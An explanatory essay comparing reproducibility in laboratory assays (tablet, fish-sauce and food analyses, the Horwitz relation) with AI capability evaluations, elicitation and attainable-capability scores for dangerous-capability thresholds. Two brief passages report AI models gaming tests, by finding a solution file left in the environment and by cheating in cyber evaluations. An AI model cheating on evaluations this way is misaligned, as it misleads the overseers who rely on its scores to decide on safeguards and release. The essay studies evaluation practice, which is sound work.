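# Why AI capability results depend on elicitation, compared with reproducible laboratory assays

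## Background: laboratory assays, AI capability tests and elicitation

An assay is a laboratory procedure that measures how much of a substance or how much activity a sample contains. Medicines regulators use assays to check that a tablet contains the dose on its label. A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to an artificial intelligence (AI) model to measure what it can do, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software. Both produce a number, and the people who act on that number usually have not done the testing.

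Competent laboratories that run a validated assay on the same material expect nearly the same result, and they have long-established ways of checking whether they get it. AI testing is much younger. The US standards agency, NIST, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Part of the difficulty is that a model's score depends on elicitation, the work a tester does to get the model to perform.

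### One tablet through an assay

Ijiri and Lourenço (2026), in *Top-down evaluation of measurement uncertainty from validation data including sampling*, assayed tablets of furosemide, a drug for fluid retention, labelled as containing 40 mg. They used a slightly adapted method from the Brazilian Pharmacopoeia, Brazil's official quality standards for medicines. The analyst puts one tablet in a 100 mL flask with about 60 mL of dilute sodium hydroxide, shakes it for ten minutes, fills the flask to the mark and filters the liquid. The analyst then dilutes 5 mL of the filtrate to 250 mL with fresh solvent. If the tablet contains the labelled 40 mg, each millilitre now holds 8 micrograms of furosemide. Finally, the analyst measures how much ultraviolet light of one wavelength the solution absorbs.

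To convert absorbance to an amount of drug, the analyst uses the same instrument to measure a second solution, made from a reference standard (furosemide of established quality). The ratio of the two readings gives the tablet's content. If the instrument reads 2% high, it does so for both solutions, so the error cancels.

The first tablet's three readings were 97.8, 97.8 and 98.0% of the labelled amount, or about 39.2 mg. The tablet passes because the readings are within the limits of 90 to 110%, which are the same as in the United States standard, USP's *Furosemide Tablets*.

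The result also needs an estimate of its uncertainty. Two more tablets from the same blister pack measured about 101% and 104%, so the tablets differed from one another much more than repeated readings of the first tablet did. Ijiri and Lourenço estimate the standard uncertainty (roughly, one standard deviation of the likely error) at 3.4% with the sampling and preparation of individual tablets included, and 2.3% without them. The 3.4% figure applies when a single tablet is used to represent the others in its batch. Analysts commonly double the standard uncertainty to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

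Which uncertainty applies therefore depends on what the analyst set out to measure, which measurement specialists call the measurand. *Terminology in Analytical Measurement* (Barwick, 2023) gives the international definition, "quantity intended to be measured", and adds that the description of a measurand should be detailed enough to leave no ambiguity. *Assay of Simvastatin in Tablets by HPLC* (2005) gives a worked calculation for a second tablet assay, of 10 mg tablets of a cholesterol drug. The analysts dissolved eight tablets together, so their measurand was the mean content of those eight. The result was 9.64 mg per tablet, plus or minus 0.25 mg. About twenty causes contribute to that 0.25 mg, including drift in the detector and static electricity on the balance. But if one of the eight tablets had held 8 mg and another 11 mg, the result could not have shown it. The content of a tablet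 and the mean content of eight tablets are different measurands, and a laboratory that reported one as the other would mislead its customer even if it made no mistake at the bench.

Some quantities are defined only by the procedure used to measure them. Barwick gives the example of lead extracted from the paint on a toy. The amount extracted depends on the solvent, the time and the temperature, so a European standard fixes all three. A different procedure would probably give a different amount. Such a quantity is called a method-defined measurand, and laboratories can still compare their results if they all follow the procedure strictly.

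Two further terms describe how closely results agree. Repeatability is the spread of results when one laboratory repeats a test on the same material under the same conditions within a short time. Reproducibility is the spread when different laboratories test the same material. For example, three weighings of a bag of flour on one kitchen scale (repeatability) will generally agree more closely than weighings of the same bag on several neighbours' scales (reproducibility). In the international vocabulary, reproducibility can cover laboratories that use different procedures for the same measurand, but some other standards limit the term to laboratories that share one procedure. Barwick therefore insists that anyone who quotes a reproducibility figure should state the conditions behind it. The same caution applies to AI, where two evaluators may run an identical script or may each build their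 own test.

### One model through a capability evaluation

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which its developer adjusted by training it on data. Most of the models discussed here are language models, which take in text and produce text, like the programs behind chatbots. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Tokens are also used to measure computing, since an answer takes more computing the more tokens the model produces.

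*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts an evaluation can have, including the capability of interest, the task, the system under test and its operating conditions, the inputs, the grading and the final metric. For a real evaluation, NVIDIA's *Reproducing Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 Evals* (2025) gives instructions that anyone can use to rerun the company's science, programming and mathematics tests of one of its language models. One test, AIME25, consists of problems from a 2025 American school mathematics competition, all with whole-number answers.

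The model receives each problem inside a prompt, the text it responds to. For example, "Summarise this letter in three lines", typed into a chatbot, is a prompt. In an evaluation, the prompt usually puts the same wording around every problem, perhaps with an instruction about how to write the final answer. Many applications also put a standing instruction, called the system message, before whatever the user types, but NVIDIA leaves it empty.

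The tester also chooses inference settings when running the model. Many chatbots let users change one such setting by switching between a quick reply and a longer period of "thinking". NVIDIA specifies three numbers for the tests in which the model reasons at length. The temperature, set to 0.6, controls how randomly the model picks each token; near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one. A "top-p" of 0.95 limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. The model can generate at most 65,536 tokens for each problem, and its output stops at that limit even if it has not reached an answer.

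To test a model on a competition problem, a tester needs only a short program that sends the prompt and collects the reply. Longer tasks need a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. A coding assistant's scaffold, for example, opens a project's files, passes them to the model, runs the code the model writes and returns any error messages so the model can try again. Without the scaffold, the model could write the code once but could not run it or see that it had failed.

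Scoring is simple here because a program can compare each final number with an answer key. For essays or research plans, people or a second model have to grade the output against written criteria. Because answers vary by chance, NVIDIA runs each test sixteen times. Thirty problems therefore produce 480 attempts, and if 400 were correct, the average score would be 83.3%. A tester could also count a problem as solved when any one of its sixteen attempts succeeds. The same outputs would then give a score at least as high, and often higher. As with the eight dissolved tablets, that score would measure something different, in this case the share of problems the model solved at least once.

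Like the assay, the evaluation has a sample, a procedure and a result, but it has no real counterpart to the reference standard. Evaluators can run a second model or a group of people through the same tasks for comparison, but there is no certified standard for mathematical ability. The procedure is also less binding. A pharmacopoeia fixes the solvent and the shaking time for every laboratory that tests the tablet against it, whereas NVIDIA's temperature of 0.6 is a recommendation for one model, and another competent tester could reasonably choose a different value.

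### Elicitation and under-elicitation

Elicitation means using prompts, settings, scaffolds or further training to get a model to show a capability. A person does this on a small scale when they ask a chatbot for a household budget, get something vague, and then paste in three months of bank statements and ask for the sums line by line. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques that include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several candidate answers and keeping the best. Testers can also have several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing used for training.

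Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. Unlike prompts and scaffolds, it changes the numbers inside the model, which produces a slightly different model. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on thousands of its old customer emails so that it replies in the house style. A tester who fine-tunes a model is measuring what the original could readily become.

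Under-elicitation occurs when a test result falls below what the model could do with better elicitation. For example, a model told to multiply two long numbers and reply with only the product may give a wrong answer, but may get it right if allowed to write out its working. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would report an inability that was partly an effect of the instruction.

Chemical assays can also give results that are too low. If a tablet has not fully dissolved, for example, some of its drug stays behind in the filter. Chemists check for such losses by adding a known amount of the substance to a sample and measuring how much of it the method finds. In the simvastatin assay, this recovery was 100.2%. AI evaluators have no routine equivalent, because they cannot ordinarily add a known amount of capability to a model and see whether the test detects it. They therefore cannot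 tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or the elicitation was poor.

Evaluators can treat elicitation as an experiment. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, sets out a common method for automated tests. The evaluator first tries ideas on a handful of items, then adjusts prompts and settings on a larger tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the items, and reports a result only from the remainder. This separation guards against inflated scores, because prompts refined on the scored items may suit the quirks of those items and little else. Models can also score too high by exploiting loopholes, such as by finding a solution file left in the test environment. The AI Security Institute still describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and reports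 that methods are often inconsistent and carry over poorly from one model or task to another.

### Why testers need to agree

When a medicine is sold in twenty countries, the authorities can share the testing instead of each repeating the same assay, but only if each can treat another's result as the one its own laboratory would have obtained, within the stated uncertainty. According to European Accreditation's *43.1 Question on Measurement Uncertainty*, official medicines laboratories mostly test whether products comply with authorised specifications, so a small disagreement between laboratories can lead to opposite verdicts. For example, if a batch contains 91% of the labelled amount and the lower limit is 90%, a laboratory that reads two points high will pass it at 93%, while one that reads two points low will fail it at 89%.

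The authorities also need a common way to decide whether a test result passes. Europe's official medicines laboratories have agreed decision rules, which EDQM, the European medicines quality directorate, includes in its guidance. For limits of 90 to 110%, Ijiri and Lourenço derive from World Health Organization guidance a maximum standard uncertainty of 3.2%, above which a laboratory should treat its decision as inconclusive. Their furosemide procedure has an uncertainty of 2.3%, but this rises to 3.4%, above the maximum, when the sampling of tablets is included. Testing two tablets instead of one would reduce it to about 2.9%.

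AI evaluation has similar reasons to divide the labour, since thorough tests take money and skilled people, and outside evaluators are often short of both. Carro and colleagues note that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy. A developer might, for example, promise extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of computer-intrusion tasks. One evaluator might measure 30% with a plain prompt, while another measures 60% with a good scaffold and a larger token budget. A government would then require the safeguards only if it relied on the second result.

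A low assay reading near the lower limit usually means that a sound batch fails and the manufacturer has to investigate. Underestimating a dangerous AI capability can be more harmful, because the result may be used to justify releasing the model, and users who later put more effort into elicitation can reach abilities that the evaluator never saw. The AI Security Institute says a main reason for its work on elicitation is that, without good elicitation, testers may badly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get from a model.

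How much does a capability result depend on elicitation, and is it enough to reverse a decision of this kind? Can evaluators make their results comparable by fixing the procedure, testing a common model alongside the new one, or reporting more of what they did? And could an outside body test the evaluators' competence, as organisers of proficiency tests do for laboratories by sending them all the same material and scoring their answers?

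## How a chemical assay is made reproducible, and how far laboratories agree

Laboratories that use the same kind of instrument can still disagree about the same sample. In Thailand, producers add iodine to fish sauce to prevent iodine deficiency, and the country's Food and Drug Administration sets a range of 2 to 3 mg per litre. In *Collaborative Study for Iodine Monitoring in Mandatory Direct-Iodized Sauce in Thailand*, Photi, Judprasong and colleagues (2023) describe a fish sauce that three laboratories tested by the same technique, a form of mass spectrometry. The laboratories reported 3.29, 1.88 and 2.70 mg per litre, which put the sauce above, below and within the legal range respectively. Photi and colleagues warn that such discrepancies could lead to unfair legal action against producers.

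Chemists have an established routine for reducing this kind of disagreement. They write out the method in full, show that it works in one laboratory, check it against materials whose content is already known, and then ask other laboratories to try it.

### Writing and validating the method

A chemist who has never met a method's inventor should be able to follow the written instructions. *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies* (Horwitz, 1995), which chemists agreed through their international union, IUPAC, requires a method's description to be clear and unambiguous. The instructions for the furosemide assay, for example, specify shaking the flask for ten minutes. If they said only "shake well", one analyst might stop after two minutes and leave some of the drug undissolved.

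Analysts find out which details of a method matter most by running ruggedness trials, in which they deliberately change the conditions and check whether the result changes. If shaking for anywhere from eight to fifteen minutes gave the same result, the method could specify that range instead of an exact time.

The next step is to validate the method, which means producing evidence that it is fit for its intended use. Companies that want to sell a medicine in Europe can follow the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), which took effect in June 2024. ICH is the council through which medicines regulators in several regions align their technical requirements.

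Two of the properties in the guideline are accuracy, which is how close a result comes to the accepted value, and precision, which is how closely repeated results agree. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is precise but not accurate. To test accuracy, a company can measure the recovery of added drug, as in the simvastatin assay, typically three times at each of three concentrations. To test precision, it measures repeatability with at least six determinations at the normal test concentration, or at least nine across the range. It also measures intermediate precision by varying the day, the analyst or the equipment within the same laboratory.

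An assay is specific if other substances in the sample do not affect the result. In the furosemide assay, for example, the analyst would count a breakdown product as drug if it absorbed the same wavelength of ultraviolet light. To check for this, a company can add likely impurities to the product, or degrade some of it, and see whether the result changes.

The range is the interval over which the method is accurate and precise enough. For a tablet assay it usually runs from 80 to 120% of the labelled content, or 32 to 48 mg for a 40 mg tablet. Robustness is the pharmaceutical term for what the ruggedness trials test, and companies normally study it while developing the method.

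A company can do all of this in a single laboratory, so a validated assay does not always have a measured reproducibility. Regulators do not usually require a trial between laboratories before they approve a medicine, although the guideline recommends considering one for methods intended for a pharmacopoeia or for use at several sites. When a company moves a method to a second laboratory, it normally repeats some or all of the validation there, or has both laboratories analyse the same samples.

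### Reference materials

The furosemide standard is a reference material, a substance or product with established properties that is uniform and stable enough for its purpose. Laboratories use reference materials to calibrate instruments and to check whole procedures.

At a training workshop for Thailand's iodine laboratories, participants tried two ways of extracting iodine from a sample, one with a strong alkali and one with acid in a microwave oven. They tested both on fish sauce with a known amount of added iodine and on an infant formula that NIST sells as a reference material. The alkali method recovered 91% of the iodine added to the fish sauce, and the acid method only 27%. The acid method also failed the accuracy test on the infant formula, while the alkali method passed.

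The three recoveries with acid agreed well, with a standard deviation of about 6% of their mean. A laboratory that used only acid and only repeated its own measurements could have consistently reported about a quarter of the iodine without any sign of error.

### The collaborative trial

Chemists run a collaborative trial to learn how a method performs across laboratories, which validation in one laboratory cannot show. Many laboratories apply the same written method to the same materials. The trial is meant to judge the method rather than the laboratories. IUPAC rules normally require results from at least eight laboratories for at least five materials. CIPAC, an international council for pesticide analysis, holds a small pilot trial first so that the organisers can drop or fix an unsuitable method before the expense of a full trial.

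The organisers of a trial must make sure that every laboratory receives the same material. *Determination of β-Galactooligosaccharides (GOS) in Infant Formula* (2024) reports a trial of a method for measuring a type of added carbohydrate, with results from fourteen laboratories in eight countries. The study director mixed each powdered formula in a large bag, packed it into 100 g pouches and split the pouches at random into two groups. This made each product a pair of blind duplicates, meaning two samples that the analyst does not know are the same material. An analyst who knew might, even unintentionally, adjust the second result towards the first. The study director also tested six containers of every product, because any difference between pouches would later look like a difference between laboratories.

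Some organisers also screen the participating laboratories. In *Determination of Cocoa Flavanols and Procyanidins* (2022), twelve laboratories first analysed a practice sample of baking chocolate. Eleven succeeded and went on to the real samples, which ten completed. Even experienced laboratories do not always follow the instructions. In *Citrinin Determination in Food and Food Supplements by LC-MS/MS* (2021), a trial of a method for measuring a mould toxin, the organisers excluded data from four of the eighteen laboratories that sent in data. Three had not made two independent measurements of each bottle, and the fourth had left out the most contaminated samples.

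The organisers then check the remaining results for outliers. One statistical test finds laboratories whose duplicates disagree too much, and another finds those whose averages lie too far from the rest. Horwitz's protocol allows no more than two laboratories in nine to be removed this way. The published precision of a method therefore describes laboratories that volunteered, followed the instructions and were not removed as outliers, and a laboratory that skips a step can do much worse.

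### Separating the two sources of spread

Duplicates from several laboratories allow a statistician to separate the variation within laboratories from the variation between them:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, excluding the scatter within each one, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation, which combines the two. The squares add because the two sources of error are assumed to be independent.

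Suppose five laboratories each test a food powder twice for a vitamin and get the following invented results, in milligrams per kilogram.

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 95 | 94 | 2 |
| B | 95 | 101 | 98 | 6 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 101 | 103 | 102 | 2 |
| E | 103 | 109 | 106 | 6 |

The differences between duplicates give the repeatability. The squared differences add up to 80, and dividing by twice the number of laboratories gives s_r² = 8, so s_r is about 2.8 mg/kg.

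The five means have a variance of 20. The scatter of the duplicates accounts for 4 of that, because the mean of two results has half the variance of a single result, which is 8. Subtracting 4 leaves s_L² = 16, so s_L is 4 mg/kg. The reproducibility variance is then 8 + 16 = 24, and s_R is about 4.9 mg/kg, or 4.9% of the overall mean of 100.

Repeating the test reduces only the first of the two terms. If every laboratory ran the assay a hundred times and reported the average, the averages would still have a standard deviation of about 4 mg/kg. Laboratory E's average would be very precise but probably still too high.

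Chemists often multiply s_R by 2.8 to get a limit that a customer can use. Two single results from different laboratories should differ by less than this limit, about 14 mg/kg here, in 95% of cases. The factor is 2.8 because the difference between two results has √2 times the standard deviation of one result, and 1.96 times √2 is about 2.8. For two results from the same laboratory, the limit is about 8 mg/kg. A gap of 12 mg/kg would therefore be unremarkable between laboratories A and E but a reason to investigate if both results came from A.

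ISO, the international standards body, gives the standard version of the calculation in *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025). The technique is evidently settled, since the December 2025 revision of that part of the standard mainly corrected typing errors, made the subscripts consistent and updated the references.

### The Horwitz relation

William Horwitz, who prepared the IUPAC protocol and worked for decades at the US Food and Drug Administration, collected results from thousands of collaborative trials, mostly of food methods. The spread between laboratories turned out to depend mainly on how dilute the substance was. It made little difference what the substance was, what it was mixed with or which instrument the laboratories used. The relation he found is:

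RSD_R = 2C^(−0.15) percent

RSD_R is the reproducibility standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and C is the concentration as a fraction by mass, so C is 1 for a pure substance and 0.000001 for one part per million. Every hundredfold dilution roughly doubles the relative spread. The last column of the table gives the predicted spread multiplied by 2.8, as in the example above.

| Concentration | Predicted RSD_R | Two laboratories should differ by less than (95% of cases) |
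|---|---|---|
| Pure substance | 2% | 6% |
| 1 part in 100 | 4% | 11% |
| 100 parts per million | 8% | 22% |
| 1 part per million | 16% | 45% |
| 1 part per billion | 45% | 125% |

The Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004) reports that trials from the 1920s fell on the same curve as trials from the 1990s, even though instruments had improved. Individual trials scatter around the curve, and about half of that scatter arises because ten or twenty laboratories are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Sampling error alone can easily make the estimate 30% off.

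Horwitz's relation stops holding at very low concentrations. At one part per billion it predicts a spread of 45%, which means two laboratories could differ by about 125% of the amount present. Their results would hardly show whether the substance was there at all, and the method would be useless. *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations* (Thompson, 2000) examined nine trials of methods for mould toxins, covering 47 materials. Nearly all of the results showed better agreement than the relation predicts. Below about 120 parts per billion, the spread stayed near 22% however dilute the toxin was, which still allows two laboratories to differ by about 62%.

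Nobody has derived Horwitz's exponent from basic principles. One conjecture is that it reflects chemists' habit of refining a method only until it is good enough for its purpose. Thompson's results fit that idea, since laboratories agreed more closely where they had to. If the idea is right, the curve shows how much agreement people have needed and worked to achieve, not a physical limit on how well laboratories could agree.

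Chemists use Horwitz's relation as a benchmark for new methods. They divide the spread observed in a trial by the spread the relation predicts, and call the quotient the HorRat. IUPAC's *Horwitz ratio* gives 0.5 to 2.0 as the acceptable range in practice. This range is wide. At one part per million, it admits any method with a spread between about 8% and 32%. The invented vitamin trial had a spread of 4.9% at 100 parts per million, where the relation predicts 8%, so its HorRat is about 0.6 and the method passes. If a method's HorRat is well above 1, laboratories using it agree less closely than experience suggests they should, and chemists may decide to improve or reject it. CIPAC's standard reporting form, *Format for the presentation of the summary of the results*, includes a line for the predicted value so that readers can make the comparison.

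### Spread within and between laboratories

A laboratory can measure its own repeatability in an afternoon, but measuring reproducibility requires a collaborative trial, which takes months and many participants. Chemists would therefore like to estimate reproducibility from repeatability. *The 'Horwitz ratio'* (Thompson and Wood, 2014) examined 95 trials of food methods reported between 1990 and 2000, with a median of 11 laboratories and 6 materials each. The ratio is s_R, the standard deviation of results from different laboratories, divided by s_r, the standard deviation of repeated results from one laboratory. (IUPAC discourages this use of the name because it invites confusion with the HorRat.) The median ratio was close to 2. If s_R is twice s_r, three quarters of the total variance comes from differences between laboratories.

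The ratio varied with the kind of analysis and was well above 2 for trace elements, such as metals present in tiny amounts. Instruments do most of that analysis, so each laboratory repeats its own result closely, but contamination and incomplete recovery differ between laboratories. For crude fibre, the ratio can fall towards 1, because the analyst has to do so much by hand that even one laboratory's repeats vary a good deal. Thompson and Wood consider a ratio of 2 a safe assumption for most food analysis, but not for trace elements or for the constituents of oils and fats. They had too few trials from other fields to say whether it applies there.

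They also found somewhat more disagreement than Horwitz had. At 100 parts per million, the line they fitted to their trials gives a spread of about 11%, compared with his 8%.

*Multiple Mycotoxins Determination in Food by LC-MS/MS* (2019) describes an international trial of a method for measuring several mould toxins in foods such as cereals, baby food and black pepper. The laboratories separated the toxins by liquid chromatography and measured them by mass spectrometry. The relative standard deviation averaged 7% within laboratories (range 3 to 22%) and 12% between them (range 5 to 28%), a ratio of about 1.7. All the values met the European Union's requirements for such methods. At the average spread between laboratories, two laboratories testing the same food could report results up to about a third apart without either having made a mistake.

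Of roughly 3,700 individual results in that trial, 84 were missing or excluded, mostly for ordinary reasons. One laboratory prepared the pepper samples incorrectly, another made an error when adding a standard to the baby cereal, and a third had serious instrument trouble.

### When laboratories choose their own methods

Laboratories in a collaborative trial all follow one procedure, but those in a proficiency test, which scores the laboratories themselves, can usually choose their own. Since each procedure has its own bias, one would expect more disagreement in proficiency tests. Thompson's *The comparison between reproducibility standard deviations from collaborative trials and proficiency tests* examined 907 food tests that a single scheme ran in 2014, each with at least 27 laboratories. For concentrations between 0.1 parts per million and 10%, the median spread was 1.01 times the value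 from Horwitz's relation. At lower concentrations it was about 25%, slightly more than the 22% found in collaborative trials.

On average, then, letting food laboratories choose their own methods reduced their agreement only slightly. One plausible reason is that laboratories with different procedures are still trying to measure the same quantity and can check themselves against the same kinds of reference material. But those ratios varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so in many tests the laboratories agreed much better or much worse than at the median.

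The three fish sauce results agreed less well. Their standard deviation was about 27% of their mean, roughly twice what Horwitz's relation predicts at that concentration, although three results give only a rough estimate. Photi and colleagues organised two rounds of comparison, each with eight laboratories, all of which extracted the iodine with alkali. After outliers were removed, the standard deviation between laboratories ranged from 7 to 22% across six samples. Photi and colleagues call this figure reproducibility, but their formula gives only the between-laboratory term, s_L, so the full spread would be somewhat larger. They recommend that the regulator widen its range of 2 to 3 mg per litre by at least 22% when it judges test results. Widening both ends by 22% would give a range of about 1.6 to 3.7 mg per litre, and all three original results would pass.

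Competent laboratories do not get identical results, and for traces of a substance their results can be far apart. But they can usually estimate beforehand how much they will disagree. A regulator who knows that two sound results may differ by 6% for a pure drug, or by 45% for a contaminant at one part per million, can set limits accordingly and can tell when a gap is too large to be normal. To meet the same standard, an AI evaluator would have to report both a model's score and how much another competent evaluator's score was likely to differ from it.

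## What a capability score measures: a fixed procedure or an attainable maximum

Evaluators cannot know how closely their scores should agree until they settle what the scores measure. Chemists face the same problem when they measure the water in a biscuit. Suppose one laboratory dries 10 g of crushed biscuit in an oven and finds that it loses 0.50 g, or 5.0%. Another uses Karl Fischer titration, in which a reagent reacts with the water itself, and reports 4.6%. Neither laboratory has made a mistake. The oven method measures loss on drying, which differs from water content because other substances, such as some flavourings, also evaporate and some tightly bound water can stay behind.

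### Quantities that depend on the method

Loss on drying also depends on the oven temperature and drying time. The Nordic food-analysis body NMKL (2024) specifies 102 to 105°C for 4 to 17 hours, and the French university AgroParisTech notes that standard temperatures and times vary with the type of product. A hotter oven would probably give a higher result, and there is no single correct temperature.

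Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards, classifies a method as Type I if it determines a value that can only be reached by that method. Its *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods* gives loss on drying as an example. Codex normally allows only one Type I method for each food and property, with no Type II or III method beside it, because a second method would define a second quantity. A record kept by the FAO, the UN's food agency, shows that when a Codex committee had two Type I drying methods for the dry matter of cheese in brine, it asked the committee responsible for that food which one it preferred.

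Two drying methods that disagree may both be right, but a food contains a certain amount of chloride whatever the analyst does, so if two chloride methods disagree, at least one is wrong. Codex can therefore approve several Type III methods for routine chloride inspection, such as two kinds of titration, and expects them to lead to the same decisions about whether a food complies. It designates one method as Type II, the reference method for settling disputes.

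*Metrological Traceability in Chemical Measurement* (Ellison and Williams, 2019) calls the method-defined measurands introduced earlier, such as loss on drying, "empirical" or "operationally defined", and calls quantities like chloride "rational" measurands.

The CCQM, the committee through which national measurement institutes coordinate their work in chemistry and biology, has set criteria for the method-defined measurands it will work on (CCQM, 2019). Among other things, the method must be internationally agreed and must be a stable reference point over time. pH meets the criteria because chemists have agreed on a convention for it, but moisture in grain does not because national oven methods "vary widely in procedures and results".

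When a method defines the measurand, the method itself cannot be biased, since its result is correct by definition, but a laboratory using it can be, as LabRulez's *Treatment of an observed bias* explains. For example, an oven that runs ten degrees too hot gives a wrong value for loss on drying at 103°C.

The result can still mislead people who take it for a measure of something else. The Kjeldahl method measures the nitrogen in a food, and analysts multiply the result by an agreed factor, often 6.25, to estimate protein. Emons (2012) warns in *What to measure?* that this estimate can include nitrogen from sources other than protein, such as the industrial chemical melamine. Melamine is two thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram of it would register as about four grams of protein. CCQM recommends defining the measured quantity more narrowly, as the amount of nitrogen in the sample, which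 remains accurate even if someone has added melamine.

### Two measurands for an AI model

An evaluator can specify an AI test as strictly as NMKL specifies an oven. A model's score under one fully specified procedure is a fixed-protocol score. NVIDIA's instructions for its mathematics test come close to a full specification, since they fix the sampling temperature, the token limit and the number of runs. If a second evaluator follows them with the same model and gets a clearly different average, one of the two evaluators has departed from the procedure or made an error.

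A fixed-protocol score is therefore method-defined, and other evaluators can in principle reproduce it. CCQM's stability requirement applies here too. For example, if the procedure uses a commercial model to grade essays and the company later changes that model, nobody can repeat the original test.

The score also needs an accurate name, such as *AIME25 at temperature 0.6* for what NVIDIA measured, even though most readers want to know about *mathematical ability*. A model that had memorised the answers could do well on the test without much ability, much as melamine raises a protein reading without adding protein. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the result is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

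Evaluators who worry about dangerous abilities usually want to know something else, namely how well the model could do if someone made a serious effort with it. This attainable capability can be written as a maximum:

A(m, B) = max S(m, e), over all methods e within B

- m is the model, in one exact version.
- e is one complete elicitation method: the prompt, the inference settings, the scaffold, any fine-tuning, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among the answers.
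- S(m, e) is the average score that m would get with method e on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking them, if the evaluator could repeat the test indefinitely.
- B is the set of limits on effort, budget and access, such as two million tokens per task, eighty hours of staff time and no fine-tuning.
- A(m, B) is the highest of these average scores, the best that any method within the limits can achieve.

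A fixed-protocol score is S(m, e), the score of model m under one chosen elicitation method e. Attainable capability, A, is the highest score that any method within the budget B can reach. Like the chloride content of a food, A does not belong to any single method, but it does depend on B. Raising the token limit can increase A but never reduce it, because every method that fitted the old limit also fits the new one.

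### Errors that run mainly one way

Suppose three evaluators test the same model on the same 200 software repairs, all within the limits just given. The scores are invented.

| Evaluator | Elicitation method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain prompt, no tools | 38% |
| 2 | Scaffold that runs the code and returns error messages | 57% |
| 3 | Similar scaffold, but with a time limit that cuts off slow programs | 46% |

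If these scores are sound, the model's attainable capability is at least 57%, because evaluator 2 reached that score within the limits. It may be higher, since nobody has tried every possible method. Each of the three scores is a lower bound, and the highest is the most informative.

The average of the three scores is 47%, which is a poor estimate of the maximum because evaluator 2 exceeded it by ten points. If three laboratories had reported 38, 57 and 46 mg of chloride per kilogram, an average would make sense, since a laboratory can read too high as easily as too low. Estimates of a maximum are mostly too low. If a fourth, careless evaluator solved only 20% of the tasks, the average would fall to about 40%, but the model would be no less capable and the lower bound would still be 57%.

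A computing budget can cause the same kind of error. In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that if an agent's score is still rising when the evaluation stops, the reported score is a lower bound.

Now suppose that six months later someone publishes a scaffold that helps a model keep notes, and an evaluator uses it to get the unchanged model to solve 64% of the tasks within the same limits. If B allows any method that fits the token and staff limits, attainable capability was already at least 64% and the earlier estimate was too low. If B allows only methods that were public on the day of the test, capability has risen, because a better method is now allowed. An evaluator should state which rule applies and date the result. Codex faces a milder version of this problem when it replaces a Type I method, because the accepted value of a food can change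 overnight although the food has not, and it sets a date for the changeover.

Three kinds of error can make a score too high. The first is chance. If three methods were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of two points, the highest of the three would on average be about 1.7 points too high. The evaluator can correct for this by running the winning method again and reporting only the new result. The second is leakage, in which the model has seen the test questions or answers during training. The third is cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If evaluator 2's model had copied some repairs from a solution file, 57% would not be a reliable lower bound on its ability to make repairs, so someone has to read the records of the run before treating the score as one.

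The one-sided error matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. A sound score of 57% shows that the model can pass a threshold of 50%, but doesn't rule out that it could pass one of 60%. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests adding a safety margin for improvements that further elicitation could produce. With a ten-point margin, for example, a developer would treat a score of 57% as 67% and count the model as over a 60% threshold.

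### Which measurand each use needs

Comparing models usually requires a fixed-protocol score, because lower bounds alone don't establish which model is more capable. If one model can solve at least 57% of the tasks and another at least 60%, the first may still be more capable. A shared procedure shows which model scores higher under that procedure, but a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's guidance on automated tests, therefore treats marking answers separately from producing them. Evaluators should always mark in the same way, but how far they standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

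A company that wants to predict how well a model will perform in ordinary use needs a test that resembles that use. For example, a shop choosing a model to answer customers' questions should use its own prompt and realistic questions, and look at the average result. It would learn little from the best of a hundred answers, because nobody will be there to pick the best one when a customer asks a question.

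The same holds for a model with many kinds of user. If 70% of people type a plain question and get correct answers 40% of the time, while the other 30% use a scaffold and get them 60% of the time, the average success rate across users is 46%. An average is the right statistic here, but its weights have to reflect how people use the model, not which evaluators tested it. NAAIMES adds that elicitation still matters, because a badly configured test would misrepresent typical use as well.

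To bound misuse, an evaluator needs to measure attainable capability under limits that match those of the people who might misuse the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the level of elicitation at what "a motivated bad actor would carry out". The AI Security Institute points out that such actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. An evaluator would therefore need different values of B for a lone fraudster with a chatbot subscription and a well-funded criminal group with a stolen copy of the model.

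A single evaluation may have to serve more than one of these purposes. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation that matches both potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For the shop's model, matching both could require two quite different tests.

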